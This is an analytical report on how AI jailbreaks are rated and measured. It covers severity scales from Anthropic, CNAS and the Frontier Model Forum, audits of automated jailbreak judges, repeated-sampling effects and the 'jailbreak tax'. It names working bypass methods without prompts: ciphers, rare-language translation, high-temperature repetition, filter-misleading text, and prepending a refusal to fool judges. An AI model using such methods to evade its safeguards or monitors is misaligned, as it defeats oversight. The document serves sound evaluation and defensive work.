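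0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* borrowed from CVSS before Anthropic's scale did, proposing a score that counts how many models and vendors a technique affects. Anthropic's breadth axis counts tasks and targets instead. A technique that worked on ten companies' models could therefore get the same CJS level as one that worked only on Fable 5, although ten companies would have to fix it.

### Objections to the scale

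The most serious objection is that developers would be grading findings against their own products. A high severity level could bring bad publicity, an expensive fix, or, after June 2026, government action. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave writes that developers listen to FAR.AI, which tests models for many of them before release, but already dispute the severity of what it finds, decide alone when to update their safeguards, and don't guarantee that they will act. A shared scale might make those disputes more precise, but it wouldn't settle them if the developer also chose the score.

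None of Anthropic's promises gives an outsider the final word on a severity score, but the company can partly answer that concern. It is drafting the framework with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and Amazon has shown that it will report a problem with a model it sells. Anthropic has also promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and share its new safeguards for independent testing. Software companies often score their own flaws under CVSS too, and that system is still useful.

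CNAS proposes that two government bodies, CAISI and the National Security Agency, take in jailbreak reports, reproduce each attack and its variants, test them on models from across the industry, and assess the severity. The Fable 5 dispute lacked an independent comparison of this kind. But the government isn't neutral either, since CAISI belongs to the department that imposed the controls.

CNAS's four criteria overlap with Anthropic's, but not completely:

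| CNAS | Closest axis on the CJS scale |
|---|---|
| Universality: one prompt, many in a domain, or several domains | Breadth |
| Unlocks: how dangerous the elicited content is | Capability gain |
| Diffusion: how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique | Discoverability, and partly ease of weaponization |
| Depth: one exchange, a conversation, or a long task by an agent | None |

Depth matters because an agent that keeps working on an attack for hours can do more damage than a model that gives one bad answer. Anthropic might count this under capability gain, but its draft doesn't address it separately.

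The scale also covers only cybersecurity, so it couldn't have graded the answers about chemistry and explosives that Pliny claimed to have obtained. The classifiers leave out fraud, scams and social engineering, which would probably worry a bank most, unless malware or another cyber element is involved. CNAS's criteria apply to any domain. Extending the CJS scale to other domains would take some work, because testers can check a computer exploit by running it on a spare machine but can't make a weapon to check whether a recipe works.

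Speed may be the biggest practical problem. Fortune (2026) describes the plan as a common scoring system and a shared playbook for responding. For the worst jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cripple a power grid, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it confirms the severity. But according to the Executive Brief, the government acted about a day after Jassy's warning, while Anthropic and its partners spent about two weeks reviewing the evidence. Even with an agreed scale, officials wouldn't have had a reliable score that Friday evening unless someone could have tested the weaker models much faster.

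### Developments since July 2026

In October, Anthropic addressed part of the problem by checking who the user is. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers of access for vetted security professionals, who get fewer blocks and Anthropic's most capable models. The models available to everyone still block most cyber work. One customer may therefore need a jailbreak for a request that another is permitted to make, and the severity of a jailbreak depends partly on which kind of access it gets around.

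The CJS draft doesn't seem to have become an industry standard, but in November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, proposed a similar CVSS-style rating for jailbreaks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) lists its criteria as capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. The first two closely match Anthropic's capability gain and breadth, and the third resembles ease of weaponization.

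## How often automated judges miscount jailbreaks

Raters can examine a single jailbreak closely to rate its severity, but calculating a success rate requires judging several thousand responses, so nearly all raters use a program to do it. Two audits from 2026 compared such programs' verdicts with human labels. In one, four automated judges would have reported success rates between 3% and 53% for the same responses. In the other, judges were only slightly more accurate than a coin flip, though the responses were unusually hard to judge.

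### Four judges on the same 596 responses

In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) tested four judges on 596 responses that HarmBench's developers had collected to check their own classifier. Three people had labelled each response, and Gao treated the majority label as correct. One judge was the HarmBench classifier, the kind of judge Microsoft uses for its safety leaderboard. The other three were small general-purpose models, each with a short instruction to say whether the response complied with the harmful request.

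Gao doesn't state how many of the responses were harmful, but the classifier's published scores fit a total of about 270, or 45%. That is enough to work out the success rate each judge would have reported:

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Success rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | – | – | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
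| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |

The classifier misses very few breaches but wrongly flags about 16% of the harmless responses. The general models are usually right when they flag something, but Qwen2.5-3B finds only 16 of the 270 breaches.

These three models are weak by current standards, and Gao also compressed them to fit on one free graphics chip and didn't tune their instructions. Better judges exist. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared the HarmBench classifier with five published judging methods that all ran on the same newer model. The best method, JADES, splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. It agreed with people on 92.3% of 400 responses. StrongREJECT, which scores how specific and convincing a response is, agreed on 89.5%, and the HarmBench classifier on 88.3%.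 The judge that Timm and colleagues used for FAR.AI's leaderboard did about as well, at 89.0%.

Accuracy can make a judge look better than it is when breaches are rare, though. In Mu's other set, 73 of the 330 responses were breaches, so a program that called everything safe would have been right 78% of the time. The judge from the JailbreakBench benchmark was right 85.5% of the time, but only 64.7% of the responses it flagged were breaches.

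Gao also took breaches that each judge had flagged correctly and added harmless text around them, leaving the harmful part unchanged. One sentence of refusal at the start reversed between 39% and 88% of the general models' verdicts. It almost never changed the classifier's verdict, but an automated search that used the classifier's public weights reversed 21 of 30 verdicts. Two people then checked 80 of the responses that a judge had misjudged after these changes and, once they had settled their disagreements, rated all 80 as harmful. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had already found in *Know Thy Judge* that small changes, such as a different style, could raise a judge's miss rate by up to 24 percentage points.

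This could distort a comparison even if nobody is trying to cheat, because models differ in style. A model that apologises and then complies might get a better score than one that just complies, although an attacker gets the same help from both.

### From a wrong count to a different risk band

Suppose 40 of 100 responses are harmful. A judge with the classifier's recall of 0.974 finds 39 of them. If 83.5% of its flags are correct, it flags about 47 responses in total. A judge with a recall of 0.65 and a precision of 0.9 finds 26 of the harmful responses and flags about 29 in total.

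Under the cut-offs in MLCommons' 2025 draft, 47% is "poor", while 29% and the true 40% are both "fair". MLCommons' relative grading would remove part of this error, but a registry with fixed cut-offs would not. If the registry rated models below a third as low-risk and those up to two thirds as medium, it would rate this model medium with the judge that gave 47% and low with the judge that gave 29%.

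The error can be much larger for a model that resists attacks well. If 50 of 1,000 attacks on such a model succeed, a HarmBench classifier with the error rates it had in Gao's data would find 49 of them but also flag about 152 harmless responses. It would report a success rate of 20% instead of 5%, and only about a quarter of its flags would be correct. The classifier would probably do better in practice, because a well-defended model gives many plain refusals, which are easy to judge. Still, the example shows why precision measured on one set of responses can't be assumed to hold for another.

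Gao recommends multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision. This works well for the classifier on the original data, lowering its estimate from 53% to 44%, close to the true 45%. It makes Phi-3.5-mini's estimate worse, lowering it from 36% to 29%. The multiplication removes false alarms but doesn't correct for missed breaches, as Gao acknowledges.

### Three reasons why a validated judge can fail

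Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, asked whether judges that do well in their developers' tests still do well in jailbreak tests. They identify three differences between the two settings, which they call shifts:

- Attack shift: an attack can produce garbled or strangely worded responses that look nothing like the ones developers used to check the judge.
- Model shift: models write differently, so a judge that reads one model's responses correctly may misread another's.
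- Data shift: some subjects are harder to judge. Subtle propaganda is less obvious than explicit violence.

To measure the effects, the researchers sent 100 HarmBench requests to four open-weight models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters, both plainly and with four kinds of attack. People rated the responses from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and anything from 3 up counted as harmful, even if the instructions wouldn't have worked. The researchers compared these ratings with the verdicts of four specialised safety judges, including the HarmBench classifier.

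The main comparison covered 2,746 responses, half of them harmful, so random guessing would have been right 50% of the time. The judges did only slightly better, with an average accuracy of 57% according to the paper's text and 53% according to a figure caption.

The shifts also interact. On responses to plain requests, the HarmBench classifier's accuracy was 45% for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, so a rater can't correct for these shifts with one adjustment per attack or one per model.

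Making a judge stricter or more lenient didn't help much either. On Llama-3.1-8B, a judge called JailJudge scored a random harmful response higher than a random harmless one 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack, compared with 50% for guessing.

Using several judges did not prevent miscounts either. On some requests, the four judges agreed almost unanimously and were still mostly wrong, which suggests that they share weaknesses. A majority vote, like the one in the red-team study of Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, helps only to the extent that the judges make different mistakes.

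### What the selection of responses does to the result

The paper mostly gives the number of human labels as 6,642 but once as 6,442. The larger number is right, because the researchers labelled 2,370 responses themselves and hired people to label another 4,272.

A more important inconsistency concerns how many responses were harmful. The paper reports 1,437 harmful responses and 5,205 harmless ones, but gives these as 78% and 22% of the total, when 1,437 is 22% of 6,642. The percentages must be swapped, not the counts, because the paper also reports that each higher rating was less common than the one below it. If only 1,437 responses had been rated 1 or 2, the three higher ratings couldn't have added up to 5,205.

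Schwinn and colleagues had people label only responses that another judge, a trained version of StrongREJECT, had already flagged. They did this to save money, since most attacks fail and labelling thousands of obvious refusals would have taught them little. Once the reversed percentages are swapped back, only 22% of StrongREJECT's flags were correct. That is worse than the coin flip in the paper's title, though the figure depends on how many responses came from each attack.

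The selection also makes the other four judges look worse than they would in a complete test. It removes the easy refusals and keeps the harmless responses that StrongREJECT wrongly flagged, which similar judges are likely to flag too. Nobody labelled the responses that StrongREJECT rated safe, so the audit can't show how many breaches StrongREJECT missed.

Imagine a complete test with 1,000 responses. StrongREJECT flags 100, of which 22 are real breaches, and the other 900 are all harmless. A second judge is right 55% of the time on the 100 flagged responses and 98% of the time on the 900 easy ones:

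| | Responses | Real breaches | Flagged by the second judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by StrongREJECT | 100 | 22 | 47 |
| Not flagged by StrongREJECT | 900 | 0 | 18 |
| Total | 1,000 | 22 | 65 |

The second judge is right about 94% of the time overall, so its developer could truthfully advertise high agreement with people. It still reports a success rate of 6.5% when the true rate is 2.2%. "Coin flip" fairly describes how judges did on the hard cases in this audit, but not their accuracy over a whole test. However, the hard cases largely determine the success rate.

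The HarmBench classifier's accuracy depends heavily on which responses it judges. It was about 90% accurate on Gao's data and 88% on Mu's larger set, but close to guessing here. The classifier's developers had built Gao's set to check it, which probably helped.

Mu's results also suggest that not every judge fails on hard cases. The set of 330 responses excluded refusals too, yet JADES was 95.2% accurate on it, and Mu's figures imply that about 81% of StrongREJECT's flags were correct. But all 330 responses came from GPT-4o mini, and Mu ran StrongREJECT's written scoring rules on a newer model, whereas Schwinn and colleagues used the older trained version. A rater who names only "StrongREJECT" as the judge tells a customer little about the error rate.

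### How repeated attempts collect false alarms

One attack in the audit sends up to 10,000 slightly altered copies of a request. As is usual in such tests, the attack counts as successful if the judge flags at least one response. False alarms therefore inflate the success rate and reduce the number of attempts an attack appears to need.

If a judge wrongly flags a share $f$ of harmless responses, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in $n$ attempts is

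$$1 - (1-f)^n$$

A judge that wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000 has a 63% chance of raising at least one false alarm in 10,000 attempts. If a test makes that many attempts at each request and counts any flag as a successful jailbreak, a model that never gave a harmful answer would get a success rate of about 63%.

Schwinn and colleagues found this effect in real data. In one comparison, the repeated-sampling attack had the highest success rate before they corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterwards. When attacks improved a prompt step by step, human raters didn't find the responses consistently more harmful as the attacks progressed, which suggests that the extra steps may exploit quirks of a judge instead of making the model's responses more harmful.

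Their remedy is to keep testing until the judge has flagged several responses to the same request. If each flag has an independent 22% chance of being correct, 13 flags give a 95% chance that at least one is a real breach. But the flags probably aren't independent. If a model never complies with a particular request, and the judge repeatedly misclassifies the same sort of harmless answer, all 13 flags will be wrong. Having a person read the flagged responses is slower but safer, and would be especially worthwhile for a leaderboard like PRISM Eval's.

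### The standard correction for judge error

A rater who knows how often the judge errs can correct the success rate. The relation between true and measured success rates from the first section also works in reverse. With FNR as the share of breaches the judge misses (1 minus recall), solving it for the true rate gives

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{observed rate} - \text{FPR}}{1 - \text{FPR} - \text{FNR}}$$

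*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) credits this correction to Rogan and Gladen (1978) and recommends estimating the two error rates from a set of human-labelled responses. The judge in the first section's example had an FPR of 7.1% and an FNR of 25%, and reported 18%. The corrected figure is (18 − 7.1) / 0.679, or about 16%, which matches the true rate.

Applied to MLCommons' averages, with the error rates it published for its own judges, the same formula gives nonsense:

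| Benchmark version | Condition | Observed violation rate | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (2025) | Without attack | 20.1% | −18% |
| 0.5 (2025) | Under attack | 39.9% | 19% |
| 1.0 (2026) | Without attack | 11.1% | −59% |
| 1.0 (2026) | Under attack | 18.7% | −42% |

A violation rate can't be −18%, so the error rates from MLCommons' labelled sets must differ too much from those on the benchmark's own responses for the correction to be useful here. The 19% is plausible but can't be trusted either, because it relies on the same error rates.

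The labelled set for version 1.0 differed from the benchmark in ways that fit the shifts Schwinn and colleagues describe. It contained no responses to two of the attacks, which MLCommons added later. Maple and colleagues noticed that the labels varied more with the system that wrote the response than with the person who labelled it. They plan to draw the next set from a wider range of systems.

As long as a judge flags real breaches more often than harmless responses, its false positive rate can't be higher than the violation rate it reports. In version 1.0, the false positive rate must therefore have been at most 11.1% on plain requests and 18.7% under attack, not 37.9%. If the published miss rate of 16.4% is roughly right, the true violation rate under attack was between 0% and 22%.

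The judge's errors affect the resilience gap less. If its error rates were the same in both rounds, false alarms would largely cancel out when one round's result is subtracted from the other's. The true gap would then be between 9 and 10.4 points, a little more than the reported 7.6. It could be quite different if attacks make responses harder to judge, as MLCommons believes they do.

### When the correction is safe to use

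The correction also fails if the judge is poor. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states that the judge must at least flag harmful responses more often than harmless ones. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the result becomes unstable when the difference between those two rates is small. If a judge flags 55% of breaches and 45% of harmless responses, the denominator is only 0.1, so a 3-point error in the observed rate becomes a 30-point error in the corrected one. The denominator for FAR.AI's judge is 0.74, which enlarges such an error by only about a third.

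*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* also points out that reusing error rates across models assumes the judge behaves the same way on all of them. That is exactly what the audit by Schwinn and colleagues casts doubt on. A rater can avoid the assumption by having people label a random sample of each model's responses in the actual test. Suppose people find breaches in 12% of the sample, where the judge flagged 20%, and the judge flagged 22% of all the responses. A simple estimate starts from the human figure and adds the difference between the judge's two figures:

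$$12\% + (22\% - 20\%) = 14\%$$

The human labels set the estimated jailbreak rate, and the judge's verdicts only correct for the labelled sample being slightly unrepresentative. Refined versions of the method give this correction less weight when the judge is noisy. The method is expensive because every new model needs its own human labels. A rater with hundreds of models might reasonably use it only for those close to a cut-off.

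### Whether a jailbroken answer is any use

Even a judge that could perfectly detect whether a model complied wouldn't show whether the attacker got correct information. This is hard to check directly because few people can tell good weapons instructions from bad ones.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, got around this by using harmless questions with known answers. They made models refuse questions about mathematics or biology, by instructing them, by training them, or by rewording a sum so that it seemed to be about something like bombs. Then they jailbroke the models and checked the answers. The jailbreak tax is the share of normal accuracy that a model loses, counting only the questions it answered:

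$$\text{jailbreak tax} = \frac{\text{normal accuracy} - \text{jailbroken accuracy}}{\text{normal accuracy}}$$

Across eight attacks, the tax (the share of accuracy lost) ranged from almost nothing to 92%. Llama 3.1 70B normally got 94% of school mathematics problems right. Under an attack in which a second model rewrites the request, it lost up to 91% of that accuracy, leaving as little as about 8% correct. How often an attack worked was not clearly related to how useful the answers were.

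A success rate can therefore rank attacks in the wrong order. Suppose one attack gets an answer 90% of the time but only 8% of the answers are correct, while another gets an answer 20% of the time and 94% are correct. The first has the higher success rate, but it produces correct answers to 7% of the questions, compared with 19% for the second.

Newer evidence suggests that the "jailbreak tax", the capability a model loses when jailbroken, isn't always high. If it were, ratings would greatly exaggerate the danger of jailbreaks. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, an Anthropic study, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five sets of harmless biology questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy. The much stronger Claude Opus 4.6, set to think for as long as possible, lost only 7.7%, and while jailbroken it still did better on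 all five sets than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak.

Most of the 28 jailbreaks hide the request in a cipher, which helps explain the trend. Weaker models often fail to decode the question, while stronger ones decode it and still have enough capacity left to answer. In the most worrying result, an automated attack added text to mislead the filters and left the question unchanged. It got past Anthropic's biology filter 92% to 100% of the time and reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by about 2%.

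Nikolić and colleagues, by contrast, found no benefit from a larger model when they compared Llama 3.1 versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Both findings may be right, because the studies used different attacks. In the Nikolić study, accuracy fell most when another model rewrote the request, which may distort the question before it reaches the target model. Zhu and colleagues used fixed templates and ciphers instead. They also tested models far more capable than the Llama models.

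Zhu and colleagues may slightly overstate what an attacker would get. They tried ten ways of asking each set of questions and reported the best, which they could identify only because they had the answers. Their study covers one developer's models, and most of the 28 jailbreaks don't get past Anthropic's current filters. Jailbreaks may also reduce performance more on longer tasks. In a preliminary test with a version of Opus 4.6 working as an agent, they reduced it by an average of 40%. Still, the conclusion that developers shouldn't count on jailbreaks to make a model less capable seems right, and it comes from a company that would benefit if it were wrong.

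The same jailbreak success rate can represent more danger on a strong model than on a weak one, because the strong model's answers are more likely to be correct. This applies to requests for technical help, where an attacker needs the answer to work, but not to breaches in which the text itself does the damage. Maple and colleagues treat the text itself as the harm in five of their eleven hazards, including hate and defamation. For example, a bank has a problem if its chatbot defames a customer, even if the model reasons poorly.

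## When two attack success rates can be compared

Even with a perfect judge, two attack success rates may not be comparable, because the testers may have measured different things. In January 2026, Chouldechova and colleagues argued that many published claims about which model is safer, or which attack is stronger, rest on incomparable rates or poor measurements. All six authors work at Microsoft, whose safety leaderboard ranks models by attack success rate.

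### Survival rates and success rates

Their analogy is a clinical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, compared with 40% on the standard one. Those figures describe the patients in the trial, but doctors want to know about future patients. For them, each figure is only an estimate of the probability that a similar patient survives three years on that treatment.

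An attack success rate is an estimate of an underlying probability. A buyer who compares one model's 18% with another's 25% is comparing two such probabilities, even if nobody has defined them.

Suppose a clinical trial compared three-year survival on the standard treatment with two-year survival on the new one. The comparison would be unsound however many patients took part, because the two probabilities are of different kinds. Chouldechova and colleagues require the probabilities to be of the same kind, which they call **conceptual coherence**. They also require **measurement validity**, which means that each rate estimates the probability it is meant to estimate. A trial would lack measurement validity if the hospital lost touch with more patients in one group than in the other and recorded them all as alive.

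A larger sample solves neither problem, because it only narrows the confidence interval.

### What defines the probability

The underlying probability doesn't exist until somebody specifies what counts as an attack and as a success. Chouldechova and colleagues do this with a **probabilistic threat model**, which has three parts:

- The success criteria define exactly which responses count as breaches. This is the ideal standard, such as an expert's ruling under a written policy, and a judge only approximates it.
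- The distribution of harmful requests covers what attackers ask for and how often each request comes up. The tester's list of requests is a sample from it.
- The conditions cover what the attacker knows and can spend, and whether the attacker develops the attack on the target or on a different model.

The tester also has to decide how to combine several results for the same request. Let $P$ be a request drawn from the distribution $\mathcal{D}$, let $R_k$ be the system's $k$-th response, and let $s$ be 1 for a breach and 0 otherwise. The probability of a breach on a single attempt, and the probability of at least one breach in $K$ attempts, are

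$$\alpha_1 = \Pr_{P \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[s(R_1, P) = 1\right] \qquad \alpha_K = \Pr_{P \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{k \le K} s(R_k, P) = 1\right]$$

Papers use "attack success rate" for more than one quantity, and even the label "Top-1" has two meanings. Some researchers use it for the share of requests on which at least one attack worked, and others for the success rate of the single best attack across all requests. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) compared these two quantities for variants of two kinds of attack on three models, and found gaps of 18 to 33 percentage points.

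A precise definition of undesirable behaviour can still be a bad one. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a tester who defines it as using the word "hibiscus". Anyone could measure that accurately, but they would learn nothing about safety.

### One attempt and the best of many

The formula for false alarms over repeated attempts also applies to real breaches. If an attack works 1% of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is 1 − 0.99^50, or 39.5%. The table shows how the result grows:

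| Attempts per request | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 50 | 39.5% |
| 90 | 59.5% |
| 392 | 98.1% |

One rater could therefore report 1% and another 39.5% for the same attack on the same model, and both would be right. A third could follow *The Great Pretender* (2026), which counts a request as breached only if every attempt succeeds. An attack that works 90% of the time would score only 0.5% over 50 attempts under that rule. The strict rule suits someone who wants to know how dependable an attack is, but counting any successful attempt is more useful to someone worried about an attacker who needs a single answer.

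The last row of the table comes from a real comparison. Huang and colleagues reported that their attack, which only varies the model's settings, succeeded on 89% of requests to Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 31% for an established attack that searches for text to add to the request. But their attack got 392 responses to each request and used a program to pick the most promising, while the established attack got one response. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving the established attack 392 attempts too, using the strings of text it tries during its search. They don't claim that it is the better attack.

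Equalising the number of attempts can reverse a ranking. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested two attacks on the open model Vicuna. An attack that repeatedly rewrites the request beat one based on fiction by 32 points when the first could use up to 25 responses and the second only one. When both could use up to five, the rewriting attack lost by 50 points. They also changed how the rewriting attack searched, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal, and they don't claim the differences are statistically significant.

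Raters still count successful attacks in different ways. Maple and colleagues count individual responses, while in FAR.AI's check on plain requests, one breach in ten replies was enough to count as a success.

### The experiment on temperature

An attack with a 1% average success rate on one attempt can have a success rate anywhere from 1% to 39.5% after 50 independent attempts, depending on how the chances of success are spread across requests. The rate reaches 39.5% only if every request has the same 1% chance on each attempt. It stays at 1% if one request in 100 always works and the other 99 never do.

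Chouldechova and colleagues showed this by rerunning Huang's experiment on the Llama 2 chat models with the same 100 harmful requests. They collected 49 responses to each request under each of 49 combinations of settings. One setting was temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token. They also added two temperatures higher than any in the original experiment.

On the 13B model, about 20% of single responses were breaches at nearly every setting except the highest temperatures. But the share of requests with at least one breach in 49 responses rose steadily with temperature. At higher temperatures, many requests that had almost never worked began to work occasionally, while many others worked less often. The average therefore hardly changed, but a persistent attacker would fail on far fewer requests.

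The following numbers are made up, but they show the effect:

| | Low temperature | High temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on 20 of the requests | 100% | 80% |
| Success rate on the other 80 | 0% | 5% |
| Average for a single response | 20% | 20% |
| At least one breach in 49 responses | 20% | 94% |

For single responses from the 13B model, the new experiment mostly contradicts Huang and colleagues' conclusion that some settings make a model more vulnerable. The high scores came from combining random settings with many attempts. On the smaller 7B model, the success rate for single responses rose more clearly with temperature, so the settings sometimes matter in themselves.

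Repeating a plain request can succeed nearly as often as using an elaborate jailbreak. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods, allowing about 50 attempts for each, and reported that the best succeeded on 88% of requests to Llama 2 7B Chat. Most of the others stayed below 60%. The plain requests, sent once, succeeded 31% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same plain requests 50 times each at a high temperature and got 83%. The two studies' judges weren't identical, so the five-point difference from the best jailbreak means little, but a new attack should have to beat repetition before anyone calls it effective.

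Nguyen and colleagues found something similar at an ordinary temperature, the default in a popular program for running open models. They sent 50 undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2 7B 100 times each. A judge based on a newer model counted half of the requests as breached, compared with 0% from the same judge in the main test. The true rate may be lower than 50%, because some of the responses were incoherent and scoring the worst of 100 responses makes false alarms by the judge more likely to count. It is still unlikely to be zero, but a test that stopped after one refusal per request would not have shown that.

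### Converting between numbers of attempts

Raters who allow different numbers of attempts could still make their results comparable if they recorded how often each request succeeded. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, describe how. They fit a curve, a beta distribution, to the success rates of the individual requests. If a rater has measured the share of requests breached within $n$ attempts, the predicted share within a larger number $N$ is

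$$\text{ASR}_N = 1 - (1 - \text{ASR}_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{a}$$

The exponent $a$ comes from the fitted curve. When many requests have almost no chance of success, $a$ is small and the success rate climbs slowly with more attempts. Suppose attackers breach 60% of requests within 100 attempts each. Within 1,000 attempts each, they will breach about 84% if $a$ is 0.4, but only about 75% if $a$ is 0.2.

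Using 100 attempts per request, this method predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of less than 2 points, while a simpler method was off by 12. The fit applies to only one combination of attack, model, judge and set of requests, so a rater would have to repeat it for each model. The method also assumes that attempts are independent, which isn't true when an attacker learns from each refusal.

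The same paper describes two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini, one of which had the lower success rate on the first attempt but the higher rate by the 15th. A rater who stopped after one attempt and a rater who continued to 15 would disagree about which attack was more dangerous, even if they used the same requests and the same judge.

### Requests that aren't harmful

An attack success rate isn't valid if the requests don't represent what the rating is supposed to cover. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests that were meant to violate the usage policies of large AI providers. Without any jailbreak, models answered 31% to 52% of them overall and 80% to 94% in categories such as adult content.

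Many of these answers were harmless. One request in the adult category asks for tips on using dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against the version of OpenAI's policy that probably applied at the time. One clearly asked for something the policy banned, seven were borderline, and two were clearly fine. Several only ask whether the model can do something, such as write campaign material, and Llama 3 sometimes responded by asking for more details. Chu and colleagues reported that jailbreaks on political topics succeeded over 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's ban on such content, but with these requests, that figure doesn't show that the models broke the policy.

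Success rates for different topics are also hard to compare because nobody calibrates how hard the requests are. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to giving a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate test in another. If attacks on a model succeed more often for hate than for crime, the tester may have written easier requests about hate. The comparison would make sense if both sets of requests came from what real users ask a deployed system. For the same reason, a high rating for bias and a medium one for jailbreak don't show that a service has a bigger problem with bias.

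### A judge that errs more on one system

The judge's mistakes would matter less to a comparison if they affected every system equally. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that are equally easy to jailbreak, with a judge that is 80% accurate on both. The judge's error rates in this table follow from the other figures:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
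| Share of breaches the judge catches | 76% | 90% |
| Share of harmless responses it wrongly flags | 16% | 30% |
| Judge's overall accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Reported success rate | 46% | 60% |

System B looks 14 points worse only because the judge flags its responses more readily. Publishing only the judge's accuracy for each system would hide this, because the accuracy is 80% for both. Raters have to report the judge's false positive and false negative rates separately.

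The choice of judge can change which model looks safer. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that two of their judges often misclassified a safe behavior of Claude 2.1 as a successful attack, an error they rarely made with other models. In the same study, the attack success rate with a rule-based judge was 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a judge that used ChatGPT, it was 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

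The choice of judge can also favor some attacks over others. Nguyen and colleagues compared eight attacks on three open models. Translating requests into less common languages had the highest success rate, 96.0%, when the judge only checked for refusal phrases, but the lowest, 2.7%, when the judge was a language model that scored how specific and convincing the answer was. On Vicuna, 31 of the 50 responses they reviewed only translated the request back into English.

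### What this means for a high, medium or low rating

A risk band has all the problems of the attack success rate it is based on, and its cut-offs add another. The registry imagined earlier rates models with a success rate below one third as low-risk and those up to two thirds as medium. If each attempt at an attack had a 1% chance of breaching a model, the model would be rated low-risk with one attempt per request, medium with 50, and high with 392.

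Enkrypt's test recipe is fixed, so two bands in Skyhigh's registry are probably the same kind of measurement if they come from the same version of the test. This provides much of the conceptual coherence that a comparison needs. It doesn't establish validity, because the same judge can still misclassify one model's responses more often than another's. Chouldechova and colleagues argue more generally that identical procedures aren't enough to make two rates comparable.

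Test results can sometimes be compared even when the procedures differ. To compare how a system handles toxic speech in English and in French, a tester needs different requests for each language but the same definition of toxic speech. Two raters using different prompts could likewise produce comparable ratings if they agreed on what they were measuring. Without that agreement, a "medium" in one registry can't be compared with a "high" in another, and existing scorecards already disagree about some models.

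### What a rater should publish

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend defining what is being measured, choosing probabilities that are worth comparing, checking that the requests are really harmful, and reporting the judge's performance separately for each system and attack. Nguyen and colleagues add that raters should give attacks equal numbers of responses and show how failures accumulate over repeated attempts. For a band to be comparable with another, a rater would have to publish:

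- the definition of a breach, including how it treats vague or incorrect answers
- the source of the requests, the number on each topic, and how often the system answers them without an attack
- the classes of attack, their proportions in the test, and whether they adapt to the target
- the number of attempts per request, and whether the rate counts attempts or requests
- the model version, its settings, the provider, the safeguards in place and the date
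- the judge's name and version, with its missed breaches and false alarms on each model
- the success rate behind the band, its confidence interval, and the cut-offs

A rater can publish all of this without revealing any prompts, so keeping attacks secret doesn't justify leaving it out. An independent reviewer could confirm that the secret requests are harmful by reading a sample under a confidentiality agreement.

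### Official guidance from 2026

US government guidance recommends many of the same practices, though it wasn't written for jailbreak ratings. In January 2026, NIST's CAISI released a draft, NIST AI 800-2. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft's practices are voluntary and mainly for technical staff at organisations that test AI, though people who buy AI should benefit too. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, reports that under the draft, evaluators should document what they want to measure and how they will use the result, report confidence intervals or standard errors, and not generalise a score beyond its scope.

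*Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton, quotes further details of the draft, which suggests publishing results for individual test items as well as averages and treats releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. The draft also notes that assessments of serious risks may look at worst-case behaviour, but it presents the number of trials per item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The Princeton researchers want repeated trials to be a basic requirement, because two models with the same average can fail in different ways, one always on the same tasks and the other unpredictably. The temperature experiment supports their view, since its single-response average also hid this kind of difference.

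In February, NIST published a companion document on statistics, AI 800-3. As NIST's *New Report* explains, it distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Confidence intervals are wider for the population, so two models can differ significantly on the benchmark but not on the population. Similarly, a rater of jailbreak susceptibility may be able to show that one model resists a particular set of 400 requests better than another does, but not that it would resist harmful requests better in general.

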